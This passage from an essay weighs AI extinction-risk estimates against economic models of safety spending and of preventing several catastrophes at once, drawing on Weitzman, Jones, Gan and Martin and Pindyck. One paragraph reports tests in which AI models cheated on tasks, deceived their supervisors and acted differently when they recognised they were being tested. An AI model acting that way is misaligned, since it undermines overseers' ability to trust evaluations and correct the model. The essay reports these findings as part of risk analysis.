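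That number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, hardly any of which concern rare events. If someone gave each of 300 independent events a 1 percent chance and none of them happened, that would already be good evidence of overestimation, since correct forecasts would produce that result only 5 percent of the time. The greater difficulty is that even an excellent record on such events would be little evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

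Skeptics suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought little about the social effects of highly advanced AI gave the same median of 5 percent, so the result did not come from a few deeply worried respondents. But this comparison cannot correct for beliefs that the whole profession shares.

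### Does doubt about the numbers lead back to precaution?

Even if nobody can defend a figure of 5 percent, precaution is not necessarily the only argument left, because unreliable estimates do not justify treating the risk as negligible. Grace replies to critics that every policy on a new technology already relies on a guess about the future, whether or not anyone writes the guess down.

Suppose a policy maker thinks the 5 percent figure is probably wrong, and that the true risk is zero if it is. She would have to give the figure less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of being right to get an overall risk below one in a million. If she gives it a 1 in 10 chance, the overall risk is 0.5 percent. The argument still rests on the probability of a finite loss, although that probability is now smaller.

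The calculation doesn't require taking every claim seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine announcing an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years, and point out that people would rightly ask for evidence. The 5 percent figure for AI likewise deserves weight only if there are reasons behind it, and there are some. Several companies are openly trying to build systems more capable than people, and nobody has a dependable method of controlling such systems. These reasons aren't enough to give a precise figure, but they make a probability below one in a million very hard to defend.

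Better estimates would not settle all of the disagreement. The philosopher Corey Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman differed less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities should count in political decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same issue when they say that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They are particularly concerned about burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models openly. Their principle is a good reason to demand more justification for a ban than for research or testing. It is a weaker reason to do nothing, because a catastrophe would also harm people who never agreed to the risk.

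### What tests of today's models can show

Society could avoid much of this argument by learning as it goes, if observations can distinguish a disastrous future from a harmless one early enough for a remedy to work. Observations of AI are plentiful, since developers and outside researchers test each new model and hundreds of millions of people use AI. It is less clear how much we can learn from these observations about later systems. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that trend would describe current technology, not the future systems people worry about.

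Suppose there is a 5 percent probability that advanced AI will be disastrous, and that today's weaker models have a 90 percent chance of showing clear warning signs if it will be and a 30 percent chance if it won't. Finding no warning signs would then lower the probability of disaster to 0.7 percent, and finding some would raise it to 14 percent. But if dangerous behaviour appears only in systems capable enough to get away with it, today's models behave the same way whether or not advanced AI will be disastrous. The probability then stays at 5 percent, however many tests researchers run on them.

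In published tests, models have cheated on assigned tasks and deceived the people supervising them, and some have behaved differently when they recognised that they were being tested. This last finding makes any test a model passes less reassuring. Examining the models' internal workings could help, but in the 2023 survey only 20 percent of researchers thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

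### Whether there is time to correct course

A smaller disaster might serve as a warning. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts think there is a one in four chance that it comes by 2031. These figures imply only about a 16 percent chance of a warning by then, although rapid AI progress would presumably raise it. The forecasters expected most such events to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which might reveal little about whether people can control a much more capable system.

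Governments can act quickly. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models Anthropic had already released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. That kind of correction works when a company runs the model on its own computers, but once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can recall all the copies.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case that there will be time to correct mistakes. In a 2025 essay, they describe AI as a "normal technology", whose effects depend on how fast people and organisations adopt it rather than on how fast laboratories improve it. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods. Hospitals, banks and armies would also have reasons to adopt AI cautiously, and they would learn from early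 failures what to fix.

Some forecasts and data are consistent with this. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in 2026, reports that the median expert expects artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities, by 2050. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expects them to be $70 billion in 2031 even if AI progresses rapidly. Governments can see such losses grow from year to year and respond.

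The first argument against relying on this is that the technology changes quickly. Half of the 241 models that Kauk tested in November 2026 had come out since 5 March of that year, so evidence about any particular model is soon out of date. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the length would grow a thousandfold in about six years.

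Forecasts of a late arrival don't offer much protection either, because they can change quickly. In the fourteen months between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' expected dates for human-level performance moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on how the question was worded.

AI might also become dangerous before most of the economy has adopted it. Its developers already use it in their own research, without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. The median respondent in 2023 gave roughly even odds that the following argument is right: once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a capable system still needs access to money, machinery and other people's computers before it can do much harm, and that society can limit that access. Whether slow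 adoption gives enough time therefore depends on how much an AI could do from inside the company that built it.

Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters in the 2026 survey agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. If the slow and rapid scenarios are equally likely, averaging the experts' median estimates for 2100 gives a risk of 6 percent. Five sixths of that risk comes from the rapid scenario, where waiting for evidence helps least.

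## How much a finite calculation says to spend on AI risk

Weitzman's formula, w = qλ/(1 + qλ), gives a finite first answer for the share of consumption worth paying to remove a risk q. With η = 2 and λ = 100, the share is 83 percent for a 5 percent risk of extinction from AI, 50 percent for a 1 percent risk and 0.01 percent for a one-in-a-million risk.

Each of these figures is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk at once. Nobody knows how to do that, so they are not recommended budgets. They also apply to a payment made in a single year, because a λ of 100 compares the value of a life with one year's consumption. If people spread the payment over ten years, the maximum is about 33 percent of consumption a year for a 5 percent risk and 9 percent for a 1 percent risk.

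Even so, the figures are large enough to support Shulman and Thornley's main claim in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They reject the argument from the value of all future generations as a guide for democratic governments, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

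An actual budget also depends on what people would lose by not building AI and how much safety the money would buy. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has written a paper on each.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster growth. His utility function is

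u(C) = ū + C^(1−η) / (1−η),

with the utility of death set at zero. He chooses the constant ū so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, based on American figures of about $250,000 and $40,000. With η = 2 and today's consumption at 1, ū is 7 and utility is 7 − 1/C. This is Weitzman's function, 1 + λ − 1/C, with a λ of 6 for one year of life instead of 100 for a whole life.

With η = 2, the function limits how good life can become as well as how bad death can be. Utility today is 6, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. With η = 1, the formula becomes ū + ln C, which has no upper limit.

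In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six years' consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption, and using AI is worthwhile. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With η = 1, that takes 40 years, by which time they are 55 times as rich and have run a one in three risk of extinction. With η = 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. If the annual risk is 2 percent, they should never start, because the risk is initially equivalent to losing 12 percent of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10 percent gain.

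In his second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction and then raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting. The last column assumes that AI also halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
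| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With η = 2 and no gain in life expectancy, the limit is almost exactly the 5 percent risk that the median AI researcher gave in 2023. Longer lives change the answer so much because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, are not subject to the upper bound on utility.

Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* gives a reason to doubt the middle row. In Jones's model, an η of 2 implies that people who are 1 percent richer value their lives about 2.2 percent more. Studies find an increase of only 0.5 to 1 percent, which implies an η of about 0.3 to 0.8. At those values, people should accept even larger risks than the first row shows. Most other evidence on risk aversion puts η above 1, so no single value fits all the evidence.

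The calculated benefits of AI can also become infinite. When Jones discounts the future very little and assumes that AI halves the death rate, people with η = 2 should accept a 91 percent chance of extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption and longer lives. The effective discount rate in this case is 0.05 percent a year with AI and 0.55 percent without it. As the rate with AI approaches zero, the value of a future with AI grows without limit, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking. The 91 percent figure depends on a tiny discount rate, just as Weitzman's results depend on a tiny floor under consumption.

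### Why a later model accepts much less risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* addresses a similar question and finds far stricter limits. With η = 1.5, growth of 30 percent a year and a 3 percent discount rate, the largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28 percent. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028 percent.) With η = 2, the limit is about 0.001 percent.

Most of the gap comes from the value of life. The paper sets utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With η = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. The amounts people pay for safety don't support a figure that high. With η = 1, a year of life is worth about 11 years' consumption, which is much closer to Jones's figure, and the acceptable risk rises to 45 percent.

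With η = 1, the paper calculates that people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. They would give up at least 10 percent to avoid risks of about 1 percent. The first figure is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because consumption in this example grows by 30 percent a year. After seven years, people who gave up 87.5 percent would be consuming as much as they do today.

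In both models, the choice is AI now or never. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds the option of pausing to work on safety. It also allows the economy to keep growing without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

### How much safety money can buy

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and 4 percent may not have been the right amount.

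The same result follows from the value American agencies place on a life, which is about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000).

In his model, the risk comes once, at the end of a period of T years. If people spend a share x of GDP each year until then, the probability of extinction is

δ(x) = δ₀ · [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(Tx)].

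Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that unlimited spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove. Jones's baseline has a 1 percent risk ten years away, with φ and ξ both equal to one half. He uses η = 2 and gives no weight to future generations.

The optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. For the United States, that is about $4.6 trillion a year, based on the paper's figures.

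This result is closely related to Weitzman's formula, which can be rewritten as w/(1−w) = qλ. Jones's condition for the best spending is

x/(1−x) = ε · q · λ,

where q is the remaining risk, λ is the value of future life in years of current consumption, and ε is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. In the baseline, λ is about 100 and ε is 0.275. So Jones has added a single factor, the effectiveness of spending, and it cuts the answer considerably.

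Changing one assumption at a time moves the best spending between 5.9 and 29.5 percent of GDP. It is lowest if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, and highest if we count one future generation as large as the present one. More effective spending can justify a smaller budget. If a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk instead of half, the best share falls to 12.5 percent, because less money is enough.

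Lashkari's doubts about η matter much less here. Changing η to 0.5 and keeping Jones's other assumptions raises optimal spending from 15.8 to about 19 percent. Jones sets the value of life directly from what people pay for safety, so η affects only how painful it is to give up a moderate share of consumption.

### When the best spending is zero

The first dollar is worth spending only if it buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. By Jones's approximation, the best spending is zero when

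ξ · T · φ · δ₀ · λ < 1.

The left side is 3 in his baseline, and about 4.2 without the approximation. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if spending were one-fifth as effective, it would be best to spend nothing.

The table compares Weitzman's formula with Jones's model at several levels of risk from the surveys and forecasts. In the Jones column, only the 15.8 percent is his own figure. The others follow from his equations with everything except the initial risk kept at its baseline value.

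| Initial risk | Most worth paying, in one year, to remove all of it (λ = 100) | Best spending each year for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (median AI researcher) | 83% | 33% |
| 1% (Jones's baseline) | 50% | 15.8% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 28% | 5% |
| 0.12% (sceptics) | 11% | 0 |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0 |

The best budget therefore depends heavily on the assumed probability. At the sceptics' estimate, removing the risk would be worth a tenth of a year's consumption, but the best budget is zero because, in this model, spending doesn't reduce the risk enough to justify its cost. The best budget becomes zero when the initial risk falls below about 0.24 percent, which is between the sceptics' estimate and the superforecasters'.

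The results that recommend spending nothing are less reliable than they look, because Jones's formula includes no especially cheap or promising projects to start with. Under this formula, spending 0.1 percent of GDP every year for ten years would lower a 1 percent risk only to 0.9965 percent. If a few early projects, such as better tests of dangerous behaviour, achieve much more per dollar than later ones, some spending is justified at far lower risks. The formula may equally overstate what later spending would achieve, since nobody knows whether trillions of dollars could remove a third of the risk.

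Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with zero optimal spending fell to 12.8 percent.

Each simulation calculates the best budget for someone who knows the parameters, but a real government has to choose one budget without knowing them. So although the best budget is zero in a third of the runs, that does not mean there is a one in three chance that we should spend nothing. With Jones's parameter ranges and a danger ten years away, the government's best choice would be about 12 percent of GDP, because the cases in which spending works well would outweigh those in which it is wasted.

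### What companies and governments spend now

Actual spending is far below every positive figure in the table. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites estimates that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and that about 400 people worked on aligning AI with human goals in 2022. Both numbers are out of date, but no comparable worldwide total exists for 2026.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that safety took about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for research in one week of 2026. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of the company's spending on computing power. If all the rest went to research, safety received about 4 percent of the total. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, over four years.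 In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

Lashkari put investment in AI at about 1 percent of American GDP in 2025, and it has grown since. Even if 6 percent of that money had gone to safety, safety spending would have been only 0.06 percent of GDP. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios. That is about as much as the country's entire investment in AI in 2025. By comparison, the United States spends 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting climate change, according to Lashkari.

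Competition gives companies some reason to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that use AI and bear the costs of its failures. These businesses therefore pay more for safer systems, and competition among them generally raises investment in safety. This reasoning applies to failures after which customers can still switch suppliers. It gives a company much less reason to pay to prevent extinction, because almost all of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers.

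Governments have a similar problem. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) points out that a country that paid for Covid-19 vaccines could give them to its own citizens first, whereas protection against extinction also helps countries that pay nothing. She estimates that American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of what Jones assumes. She also notes that in 2025 the American government kept its budget for planetary defence but cut spending on AI risk.

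Chevalier's asteroid figure does not show that Jones values lives too highly. She assumes that each additional dollar buys as much safety as the last. If the cheap opportunities run out, a low cost per life may only reflect how cheap the first protection was. More fundamentally, she questions whether the loss from extinction equals the sum of everyone's individual deaths. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse than that, which would justify more spending, while Chevalier allows that the public may consider it less bad.

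### The unknown effectiveness of safety research

Jones's ξ is an assumption. As Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe. Getting this effect wrong has large consequences. In Gan's example, a regulator wants to keep the risk near 1 percent a month and delay AI by no more than a year. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the example assumes, no division of compute can meet both goals.

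The example uses numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI advances in 18 months from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 percent chance that people lose control of it along the way. Gan assumes that a year's pause at the start would cut that chance to 40 percent, and sets the productivity of safety research to match.

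Gan's paper on compute then calculates how much a lab could reduce the risk by moving some compute from customers to safety. If customers gave up about two months' worth of services and the lab did much of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the risk were lower to begin with. Customers would lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months, but less than 0.4 percent of those they would receive over five years, because AI becomes so much more useful later.

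That is a very good return compared with Jones's model, where spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years removes a third of the risk. But both results depend on the modeller's assumption about how much money or compute improves safety. Gan's assumption is also optimistic because it treats knowledge from early safety research as keeping its full value for much more capable systems.

### The cost of delay

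Lashkari objects that Jones separates how much to spend on AI safety from how fast to develop AI, which is hard to do in practice. Most proposals for making AI safer also affect how fast companies develop it, so part of their cost is that AI's benefits arrive later. In Gan's model, for example, a lab that halves the share of compute it gives to research on new capabilities finishes about four months later.

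Jones's first paper can be used to estimate how much is lost by waiting to adopt AI. Suppose η is 2, AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent, and adopting it now carries a 5 percent risk of extinction. Waiting one year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 4.9 percent. If AI would also halve the death rate, waiting also means more deaths, so the risk has to fall to about 4.4 percent.

With an initial risk of 1 percent, the same one-year delay is harder to justify. It would have to lower the risk to about 0.8 percent if AI only raised growth, and to less than 0.4 percent if AI also halved the death rate. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases and thinks extinction is unlikely can therefore oppose a delay without treating extinction as a small loss. They could still support spending on safety research that does not slow AI down.

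## Several catastrophes and one budget

The budgets for AI safety are calculated as if AI were the only catastrophe people must pay to prevent. Nordhaus's remark about a "sea of anxiety" is about facing many catastrophes. If every danger justified spending everything, people would have no way to divide their income among the dangers. They can divide it if the losses are finite, but the value of preventing one catastrophe then depends on what they do about the others.

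### Why infinite losses cannot rank dangers

With η = 2, deflecting a killer asteroid gains nothing if a particle collider might still reduce consumption to zero, because expected utility is minus infinity either way. Only removing both dangers would help, and society should give up anything short of all it has to do that.

We can still rank the dangers by comparing them at a finite value of the VSL-like parameter λ and then raising it. If the asteroid is 1,000 times as likely as the collider disaster, its expected loss is 1,000 times as large at every λ. We then know which danger is worse but not how much to spend, because the share of consumption worth paying approaches 100 percent for both as λ rises.

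The same method gives a stranger answer for the tails in Weitzman's theorem. As the floor D under consumption falls, expected marginal utility grows roughly in proportion to

D^(−η) / [ln(1/D)]^(n+k),

where n + k measures how much people know about the danger. If n + k is 20 for one danger and 10 for another, the expectation for the second eventually exceeds the first by any factor we care to name. The less understood danger would take absolute priority, even if there were only a one-in-a-trillion chance that it existed at all.

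### Remedies with bad tails of their own

Protection can be dangerous too. Besides geoengineering, Weitzman mentioned other responses to climate change that might have bad tails, including nuclear power and storing carbon dioxide under the ocean floor, where it might escape. In his 2011 article, he advised weighing the tail of each proposed solution against the tail of climate change.

Society cannot follow the dismal theorem if the tail risks of warming and geoengineering both carry an infinite expected loss. It would have to pay any price to deploy geoengineering, in order to avoid catastrophic warming, and also pay any price to prevent its deployment, in case geoengineering itself proved catastrophic.

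A limit on disutility makes the comparison possible, and often its exact level doesn't matter. Suppose reflective particles in the stratosphere would lower the chance that warming ends civilisation from 0.5 to 0.1 percent, but would have a 0.1 percent chance of ending it themselves. They would lower the total risk by 0.3 percentage points. The value of λ matters only for deciding how much to pay for that reduction.

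### Why one danger changes the value of preventing another

Pindyck raised the budget problem in 2010. Suppose people would pay 10 percent of GDP to avoid a climate catastrophe if it were the only danger. He pointed out that other catastrophes, such as nuclear terrorism or a highly contagious "mega-virus", might be just as likely and come sooner, with less warning. If there were 12 catastrophes and people would pay 10 percent of GDP to avoid each one, society would have to spend 120 percent of GDP.

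Pindyck identified two opposing effects. Other dangers make people expect to be poorer, which raises the value of protecting the consumption they will have left. But the money to avert those dangers must come from the same income, and he thought this effect would dominate unless there were only a few dangers.

Martin and Pindyck (2015) worked out the theory in *Averting Catastrophes*. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless people prevent them. Each halves consumption, so the two together leave a quarter. With η = 2, no discounting and present consumption of 1, total utility over the two periods is −(1 + 4) = −5 if both happen. Before counting the cost of prevention, it is −3 if people prevent one and −2 if they prevent both.

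To prevent only one of the two catastrophes, people would give up 40 percent of their consumption in both periods, which is the share w that solves 3/(1−w) = 5. If the other catastrophe did not exist, the equation would be 2/(1−w) = 3, and they would give up only 33 percent. To prevent both, they would give up 60 percent, which is less than twice 40.

Now suppose each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption to prevent. Each project looks worthwhile on its own, since 35 is less than 40. But total utility is −3/0.65 = −4.62 if people prevent one and −2/0.65² = −4.73 if they prevent both. Preventing both is better than preventing neither, but preventing only one is best.

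Martin and Pindyck explain this by saying that people who have paid for the first project have less left, so further payments hurt more. That is true, but under CRRA utility, being poorer does not change the share of their remaining consumption that people would pay for the second project. That share falls from 40 to 33 percent, and the second project becomes harder to justify, because the first project has removed the other danger, which had made the second more valuable.

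### Benefits add and costs multiply

In the full model, consumption grows steadily and catastrophes of each kind strike at random, possibly more than once. Each one permanently reduces consumption by a random fraction. The chance that it leaves less than a share c of consumption is c^b, the kind of tail that Nordhaus fitted to national economic collapses. With η = 2, expected utility is

−1 / [δ + g − Σ rᵢ/(bᵢ − 1)],

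where δ is the discount rate on future welfare, g is the growth rate and rᵢ is the average number of catastrophes of kind i per year.

Martin and Pindyck set δ and g at 2 percent each. Their main example has seven dangers, which together subtract 0.0136 from the denominator and leave 0.0264. One of them, a mega-virus with r = 0.02 and b = 5, accounts for 0.005 of the reduction. Removing the virus would raise the denominator to 0.0314, and people would give up 15.9 percent of their consumption forever to remove it. If the virus were the only danger, they would give up 12.5 percent.

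Because each danger has its own term in the sum, the benefits of preventing several dangers add up if we measure them in utility. Let w be the share of consumption that people would pay for a project and τ the share that it actually costs. Then define

B = (1−w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1−τ)^(1−η) − 1.

The best set of projects is the one that maximises

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s).

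If people carry out project 1, project 2 is worthwhile only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁.

At η = 2, B equals w/(1−w), which equals qλ in Weitzman's formula. So if preventing each of Pindyck's 12 catastrophes alone is worth 10 percent of consumption by that formula, preventing all of them is worth 57 percent, rather than the 120 percent we would get by adding the separate values.

Choosing projects one at a time, best first, can lead to the wrong set. "Averting Catastrophes" gives an example with η = 2 in which the first project costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption, while two others each cost a fifth and are worth three eighths. If people could carry out only one project, they should choose the first, but the best plan overall is to carry out only the other two.

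Higher risk aversion usually means that fewer projects are worthwhile. Suppose there are many small catastrophes, and preventing each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. People should prevent 17 of them if risk aversion (η) is 2, nine if it is 3 and six if it is 4. If η is 1, people should carry out every project that is worth more than it costs.

### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the model to seven dangers, using numbers they describe as speculative and largely illustrative. In the table, the columns headed "only danger" follow from their equations, and the other columns give their own assumptions and results. The last four columns show the share of consumption people would give up forever to prevent each catastrophe.

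| Catastrophe | Events per year | Average loss | Cost | η = 2, all seven present | η = 2, only danger | η = 4, all seven present | η = 4, only danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 3.3% | 18.0% | 5.3% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | 6.3% | 14.1% | 3.7% |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 3.2% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
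| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 9.6% | 2.2% |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 3.5% | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

With all seven dangers present, every project is worth more than it costs at both values of η. At η = 4, the amounts people would pay to prevent each danger separately add up to 91 percent of consumption, but they would pay only 44 percent to prevent all seven together.

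With η = 2, the best plan is to prevent five of the seven catastrophes, leaving out climate change and earthquakes. With η = 4, it is to prevent four, including climate change, and leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Climate change is included at the higher η because a climate catastrophe is rare but severe, and a higher η gives much more weight to severe losses.

At both values of η, the projects worth carrying out are exactly those that would be worth their cost if no other danger existed, as the "only danger" columns show. The other projects look worthwhile only because the remaining dangers could make people poorer, so they stop looking worthwhile once society has dealt with most of those dangers.

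Judging each project separately is also a fairly small mistake here, and far better than doing nothing. With η = 2, the best five projects are worth as much as a permanent 28 percent rise in consumption, after costs, and all seven are worth 27 percent. With η = 4, the figures are 51 percent for the best four and 48 percent for all seven.

The inputs are weak. The figure for nuclear terrorism is based on estimates of the chance of an attack on the United States within ten years, and it averages one of about 50 percent with others of around 5 percent. The rates for floods, storms and earthquakes are averages per country, so they do not describe the same population. Most of the costs are guesses, and the list leaves out nuclear war, asteroids and nanotechnology.

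The model also works only if expected utility is finite, which requires that b be greater than η − 1 for every danger and that the dangers together not outweigh growth and discounting. With the numbers in the table, expected utility falls to minus infinity at an η of about 4.3. If climate change had the b of 2.36 that Nordhaus estimated from the largest national declines, this would happen before η reached 3.4. Martin and Pindyck cite a range of 2 to 5 for η, so expected utility can still fall to minus infinity at ordinary levels of risk aversion unless disutility has a limit.

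### Deaths and extinction

The loss from the mega-virus is mostly a loss of life. Martin and Pindyck assume that a pandemic would kill 3.5 percent of the population, somewhat like the influenza of 1918. They value a life at six times lifetime consumption, and calculate that killing some share of the population is then at least five times as bad as lowering everyone's consumption by the same share, so the pandemic's toll is equivalent to losing about 17 percent of consumption. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* explains that deaths are worse because each victim loses all utility, whereas people whose consumption falls lose only a little.

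Martin and Pindyck (2019) later added deaths to the model in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* and found that people would pay 10 percent or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. Even with deaths included, each danger raises what people would pay to prevent the other, so part of that amount comes from the risk of economic collapses.

Extinction reverses this relationship, because people who die in one catastrophe cannot suffer from another. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 50 percent chance of ending civilisation this century. The chance of surviving both is 25 percent. Removing one danger raises it to 50 percent, and removing the other then raises it to 100 percent. The second project therefore adds twice as much to the chance of survival as the first, and a danger that nobody can remove reduces the value of preventing any other extinction risk.

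At lower probabilities this hardly matters. If AI and engineered pathogens each have a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, removing the first risk adds 0.99 percentage points to the chance of survival, and then removing the second adds 1 point. With η = 2 and λ = 100, it would be worth paying half of one year's consumption to remove either risk and about two thirds to remove both.

### What a long list changes

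In Martin and Pindyck's model, if a danger would be worth preventing were it the only one, it is still worth preventing no matter how many others there are. Other dangers can only make people poorer, and when η is above 1, poorer people would give up a larger share of their consumption for protection. This result is a stronger answer to Nordhaus than Weitzman's reply that there are only about half a dozen serious candidates, because it holds for any number of dangers.

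Whether a long list of projects can crowd out a good one depends on how people measure costs. Martin and Pindyck treat each cost as a share of whatever consumption remains after paying for the other projects. If projects cost fixed sums instead, crowding out is possible. In the earlier example of two catastrophes that each halve consumption, suppose that preventing each costs 30 percent. Either would be worth preventing if it were the only one. If the second payment is 30 percent of what remains, total utility is −4.08 when people prevent both and −4.29 when they prevent one, so they should prevent both. If the second payment is 30 percent of their original consumption, preventing both gives −5, no better than preventing neither, and they should prevent only one.

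When each project costs a small fraction of a percent of consumption, the two ways of measuring costs give almost the same answer unless there are a great many projects. The length of the list then mainly affects the total cost. When the costs are large, society has to compare the projects with each other. Any of them might be rejected, and the length of the list alone isn't enough to tell which.

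One project can also address several dangers. In the example with η = 4, preventing bioterrorism is not worth a separate 3 percent of consumption. But if the same intelligence work and inspections could stop both nuclear and biological attacks for 4 percent, that would be better than spending 3 percent to stop nuclear attacks alone.

Society can usually reduce a danger without eliminating it. Martin and Pindyck also consider projects that only make a catastrophe less frequent, and they find that halving its frequency is worth more than half as much as eliminating it. If the first steps against each danger cost almost nothing and later steps become steadily more expensive, the best policy is to do something about each one.
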